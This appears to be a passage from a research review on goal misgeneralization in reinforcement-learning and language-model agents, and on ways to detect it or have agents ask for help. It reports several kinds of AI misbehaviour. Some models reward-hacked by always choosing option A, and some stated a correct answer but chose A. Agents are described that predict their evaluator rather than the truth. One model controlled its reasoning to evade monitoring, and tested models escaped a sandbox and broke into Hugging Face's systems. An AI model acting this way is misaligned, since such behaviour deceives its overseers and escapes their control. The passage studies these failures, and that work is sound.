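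Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass. She forgets about lava because the training maps have none, but it covers 5% of the test maps. A robot that took her reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design tended to avoid it because it allowed for the possibility that she disliked lava but had had no reason to say so.

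Another of their tests is closer to the problem of the coin and the exit. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test maps, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The written reward relies on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The robot that used inverse reward design considered both rewards and went to a target on which the sensors agreed.

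If the robot maximizes the average reward over all the possible reward functions, its doubt has no effect, because it plans as if it were certain of their average. The researchers instead had the robot choose the path with the best result under the least favourable reward function. This worked better when they took the worst case separately at each step than over the whole path.

At the T-junction, no target satisfies both goals. The worst case is the same whichever way the robot turns, so if asking for help has little downside, the robot would do better to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention asking for help as one use of this kind of uncertainty, but their experiments test only whether the robot avoids lava.

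The method has several limitations. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The robot's set of possible rewards must include something close to the true one, and the calculations require solving planning problems, which is difficult in complex environments. The method also performed poorly when the robot sorted each square into a known type of terrain before evaluating it, because the robot could mistake lava for the target.

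Two papers from the following year developed the idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* keeps the same central assumption and assumes little about the set of possible rewards, except that the robot can perform Bayesian inference over it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot treats each reward as evidence. A reward written for an environment with the coin on the left can show which goal the designers intended, but only if they think to include that environment.

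### Reading the policy

A person who can understand the agent's policy may notice before deployment that the agent has learned the wrong goal. This is hard with a neural network but easier with a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a decision tree directly.

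His case study, which first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses a grid world called DistShift. The goal is always in the top right corner, and the lava is always in the same place. The SYMPOL agent reached the goal consistently, but its tree contained no general rule for finding it. The agent had learned to avoid lava and to follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left.

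Marton then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. After he retrained the agent on levels with random positions, it solved the new levels. The new tree included rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it. Neural network policies failed in the same way when he moved the goal, but this would have been harder to predict by inspecting them.

Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck hasn't clearly kept its skills. Following a wall may be closer to a memorized routine than to pursuing another goal. The case study is still good evidence that inspection can reveal a rule that works only in training.

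Other methods train a neural network first and then build a decision tree that copies it. Marton warns that the tree may behave differently from the network, so someone reading it may be inspecting the wrong policy. He found that reward dropped sharply after copying in several control tasks. But in DistShift, the copied trees scored 0.952 and 0.954, slightly above SYMPOL's 0.939. Those scores show no loss of performance there, but the trees may still have made different choices from the network.

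The DistShift agent sees only a three-by-three grid of squares, so each question in its tree has an obvious meaning, such as whether there is lava straight ahead. Questions about individual pixels in CoinRun would be much harder to interpret. Marton notes that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. For now, the case study supports inspecting small policies with meaningful inputs.

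Lee and colleagues suggest an intermediate approach for image classifiers, which is to highlight the part of an image each head relies on. They tried it on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer for a training image, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. A person who knew the photograph mattered could choose the right head without any labels from deployment.

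### What each kind of information provides

| Information | Shows that goals conflict | Shows which goal was intended | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentor's reply | Yes, if it contradicts the agent's choice | Yes, in a distinguishing situation | Someone must start the exchange in time |
| Unlabelled deployment data | Yes, through disagreement between heads or reward functions | No, a person still has to choose | The data must include cases where the goals differ |
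| A goal in words | Sometimes, if a language model looks for possible conflicts | Yes, if the system understands the words | The agent must be able to act on the instruction or feedback |
| A reward checked only in training | Yes, among the rewards the robot considers | No | The robot must know the training conditions and have a suitable set of possible rewards |
| Inspection of the policy | Yes, if a person can read it | No, the reader must already know | The policy must be simple enough to understand |

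## Language-model agents that are asked to stop or check

Developers can state the intended goal, such as "get the coin", in a language-model agent's prompt. The agent can represent that goal because the model read about coins before it became an agent. A CoinRun agent, by contrast, starts training with no concept of a coin, and nobody tells it to get one.

Training can still leave the meaning of the instruction open. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually post-train it, partly by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Suppose every post-training task with the instruction "fix this program" comes with tests, and the model earns reward when they pass. The model could learn to interpret the instruction as fixing the program or as getting those tests to pass. If the tests are thorough on every training task, both interpretations earn the same reward. On a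 later task with weak tests, they can lead to different behavior, because a program that is still broken may pass.

The model's pretraining favours the ordinary meaning of "fix", an advantage the CoinRun agent never had. Experiments are needed to show whether this advantage survives post-training, and in early 2026 Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models. He notes that such studies are difficult partly because the pretraining text is enormous and usually private, so researchers can't easily tell which situations are new to a model. Later experiments avoid this problem by building the ambiguity into post-training.

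### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into questions with four options. The correct option was always A in one version of the training set, while its position varied in the other. The models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format, so in the first version, choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problem. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

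Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, got about 67% of these problems right after training with the correct answer in varied positions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems despite the same ambiguous reward. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model was larger than several that did at least as well.

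Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. An AI judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a simpler check that extracted the final number found it in 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. In one example, the model's written reasoning explicitly rejected A before the model selected it.

An ask trigger could use this mismatch. The reasoning and the chosen option pointed to the same answer in training, so when they disagree, the model has reached a distinguishing situation. A program could compare them without knowing which one the developers wanted. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the simpler check found a correct number with a wrong choice in 29% of questions, or about two-fifths of the questions the model got wrong. The trigger would miss cases where the model had stopped solving the problem and written reasoning to fit A. Nobody has tested the trigger in this experiment.

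The training schedule may have made the models more likely to learn the shortcut. In the first stage they gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the answer before their reasoning, so they practised choosing A before they had room to work out the answer. "Choose A" is also closer to a habit than to a goal that an agent pursues over many steps.

However, the habit of choosing A did spread. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. Given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was A and never when it was B. This test used a single prompt, but swapping the options shows that the choice depended on position rather than a preference for harm.

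*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. Mishra and colleagues' models, by contrast, had no bad examples to learn from, since every rewarded answer was correct.

Retraining on shuffled options corrected some models but not others. After 200 further steps, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose option A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Developers who retest a model only on the kind of task they used to correct it could miss this.

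### How training can widen a small preference

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse what reward does to a model that already leans slightly towards one of two equally good policies. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has a weight wᵢ, its share of the mixture, and earns an average reward rᵢ. The weights come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ:

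wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

Training moves these numbers in the direction that raises the mixture's average reward, R, fastest. Each number changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R), where wᵢ is the policy's weight and rᵢ is its reward. The number for a policy with above-average reward rises, and it rises faster if the policy already has a large weight. When two policies share the highest reward, the one that starts ahead pulls further ahead, as long as the mixture still contains a worse policy. If every policy earns the same reward, rᵢ − R is zero and the numbers don't change.

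Suppose a mixture gives 30% weight to a policy of going to the exit, 10% to a policy of going to the coin, and 60% to a useless policy that earns nothing. The coin and exit are always together in training. By the time training has cut the useless policy to 1%, the exit policy has about 95% and the coin policy about 4%. The odds favoring the exit policy over the coin policy have risen from 3:1 to 24:1, whereas Bayes' rule would have left them at 3:1. In this model, learning the skill also creates confidence about the goal.

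Real networks don't keep a fixed list of policies, so the researchers built models that roughly do. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer under one of two names. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then gave rewards only on questions labelled A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, though the questions differed only in their labels.

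Bob earned less reward than Alice in that training, so the experiment shows reward suppressing a worse policy. It doesn't test whether the gap widens between policies that earn equal reward.

Another of their models was given tasks labelled by year. After training on 2025 tasks, it performed badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with the 2027 ones. This complicates any plan to correct agents by continuing to train them after deployment, since each correction may apply only to the conditions in which it was made. However, Barzdukas and colleagues created these failures deliberately and don't claim that natural ones look similar.

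### Predicting the engineer instead of judging the code

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the clearest formal case for language models, and the case holds even if the model understands its instruction perfectly. In the paper's example, an agent learns to judge code from a human engineer's labels. The table shows where the two goals the agent could learn agree and where they conflict.

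| Code | Agent that reports its own judgement | Agent that predicts the engineer | Answer the engineer would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious flaw, in training | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| Subtle flaw, in deployment | Flawed | Correct | Correct |

Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for the agent that predicts the evaluator's feedback. Their Theorem 5.2 concerns training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes but would make some under other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof uses one utility function that rewards the truth and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two give the same rewards while the evaluator is right, so the theorem follows from Lemma 1, which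 covers training that rewards two goals equally.

Indifference is a substantial assumption, and whether it holds depends on what the developers know about the method. A model trained on a lot of honest writing may tend towards honesty, and the analysis of mixtures suggests that further training could strengthen that tendency. But it could just as well strengthen a tendency to please the evaluator. The theorem applies to developers who can't tell which tendency their model has, whatever the model would actually do.

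Like Lemma 1, the theorem doesn't measure the damage. Its proof assumes that the evaluator's mistakes under some new conditions are enough to make the two utility functions diverge substantially. But if the engineer misjudges one program in 1,000, the simulator is wrong only that often.

Mistakes during training are worse. Under some technical conditions, a companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's errors follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer who labelled code like that in the table's last row during training would penalize the honest agent for being right. Unpredictable errors don't have this effect, because the agent's best guess about the truth may still be its best guess about the label. If feedback is careful enough to avoid predictable errors, the failure is still possible but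 no longer certain.

Asking for help works differently here than in CoinRun. Suppose the simulator estimates a 90% chance that the code has a subtle flaw and a 99% chance that the engineer will call it correct. It answers "correct" with 99% confidence, so a trigger based on low confidence in the answer wouldn't prompt the agent to ask for help. If the agent asked anyway whether the code was correct, the engineer would give the same mistaken answer. The engineer can't settle whether the code is flawed, but can say whether the agent should report its own assessment or predict the engineer's. A useful question would be, "You would probably pass this code, but I expect it to fail. Which should I report?"

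An honest agent, as Friedl and colleagues define it, wouldn't necessarily raise the matter either. It reports the answer it considers most likely, without a probability, so it says "flawed" whether it is 51% or 99% sure. It would need a separate way to express doubt.

Their result covers training that depends only on what the agent does. It does not cover feedback based on the network's internal workings, and the researchers suggest interpretability methods as one source of such feedback.

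Another approach is to check each step of a model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, finds that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from maths, where people can check individual steps. That evidence doesn't show that the method would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about goals

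Language models contain some usable information about their own uncertainty. In 2025, Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each model's top answer as the measure of its confidence.

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Base models, which have had no post-training for conversation, were well calibrated, but chat models were not, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated than weaker ones.

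A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones even when it is badly calibrated. Plaut gives the example of a model that always assigns 0.9 confidence to its correct answers and 0.8 to its incorrect ones. A threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. Across both base and chat models, higher confidence predicted correctness, and it was a better predictor in more capable models. Plaut concludes that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it.

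That helps when developers can set a trigger's threshold from past results. It helps less if they want to calculate the threshold from how much harm a question and a mistake would each do, because that calculation needs accurate probabilities.

Each of these questions had one right answer, and a model could be unsure because it didn't know that answer. An agent can also be unsure about its goal without missing any such fact. For example, an agent told to "delete the old backups" may know the date and contents of every file and still not know whether "old" means more than a year old or replaced by a newer copy. If post-training has always rewarded deletion by date, the agent may select files by date with 99% confidence, but that confidence is only about which files fit the reading it has already chosen.

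Confidence could fail as a warning sign in the models that learned to choose A. A model that picks A on 99% of questions presumably gives A a high probability whether A is right or wrong, so its confidence no longer distinguishes correct answers from errors.

Novelty scores have a similar gap. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, a network that estimates quality. With 512 answers to choose from, this method picked a correct one for 71.5% of maths problems, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. The larger pool contained more odd answers that the reward model scored too highly.

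The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from each score. Accuracy with 512 answers rose to 81.1%. Predicting a random network's features worked much less well, so the choice of features mattered here too. The method penalizes answers that look unusual, so it would not penalize a proxy that has become routine, such as choosing A after training in which every answer is A.

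### Permission to quit

Plaut also describes a 2025 experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues on agents that use tools such as web browsers. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which a language model scores each run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. There was no obvious way to train an expert for these tasks, so the agents could abandon a task but couldn't hand it over to an expert.

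The researchers ran 12 models with three prompts. One was ToolEmu's standard prompt, and another added that the agent could quit at any time. The most detailed prompt required the agent to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information about what it should do.

| Addition to the prompt | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
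|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Detailed instructions on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained more safety, 0.64 on average, though some also lost more helpfulness. These are large gains from a few lines of text. A colleague who didn't know the specifics of the experiment wrote the detailed instructions, so they weren't tailored to the tasks.

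It isn't clear that quitting was responsible, because the detailed prompt also included an instruction to think about negative consequences, and the experiment had no safety prompt that left out quitting. Plaut plans to add one and wants to see whether the result holds on other sets of tasks.

The agents evidently didn't follow the detailed instructions literally. An agent using real tools can rarely rule out negative consequences, so a literal reading would have ended most tasks, and helpfulness would presumably have dropped by far more than 0.03. The models used judgement about which risks were worth stopping for. That makes the prompt practical, but also reliant on what the models have learned to regard as risky.

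An instruction to quit when unsure about the task is close to what the agent at the junction needs, but it works only if the agent is unsure. An agent that has settled on deleting backups by date has no reason to think the instruction applies, and one not inclined to ask could ignore it. The ToolEmu result shows that current models can respond to risks they recognize. But the tasks weren't built around a proxy goal that training had rewarded, so they don't test whether the models would recognize a conflict between that goal and the intended one.

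### Whether deployed agents ask about their scope

In ordinary work, different readings of an instruction are most likely to conflict over what the user has authorized. For example, an agent told to get a report out by noon may be able to use a colleague's account, but nobody may have said whether it is allowed to.

Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company had taken care to teach GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, "to stay in bounds of what the user intended", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding-agent tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

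The overview gives no figure for how often Astra asks when its authorization is unclear. An agent can stay within scope by asking, by refusing, or by correctly guessing what the user would allow, and a count of flags doesn't distinguish between these. An agent that guesses well on familiar tasks could have an excellent record and still act without asking the first time it guesses wrong.

Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also told readers to consider the evidence that the model can sometimes recognize an evaluation. If an agent behaves differently when it recognizes one, the change from evaluation to ordinary use is itself a distribution shift.

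The system card also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The evidence still weakens the case for a trigger based on conflicts between an agent's reasoning and its actions, since such a trigger works only if the written reasoning reveals those conflicts.

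In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A breach like this could result from goal misgeneralization, a badly written reward, or a misunderstood instruction. To attribute it to goal misgeneralization, investigators would have to identify a proxy goal the models had learned and show that they were pursuing it.

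*Drift-Bench* (2026) is closer to a direct test of asking for clarification. It gives agents faulty instructions, lets them ask questions over several turns, and includes the risks of acting on a misunderstanding. It separates faults in the user's intent from false premises, wrong parameters and unclear wording, so evaluators can examine doubts about the goal separately.

A test for scope could use pairs of tasks that are identical except that the user has authorized the risky step in one and left it open in the other. An agent that asks in both is reacting to the risk, while one that asks only in the second is responding to the missing authorization. The pairs would also need to include kinds of permission that post-training never covered, because an agent can learn to ask about other people's accounts without learning to ask about anything else.
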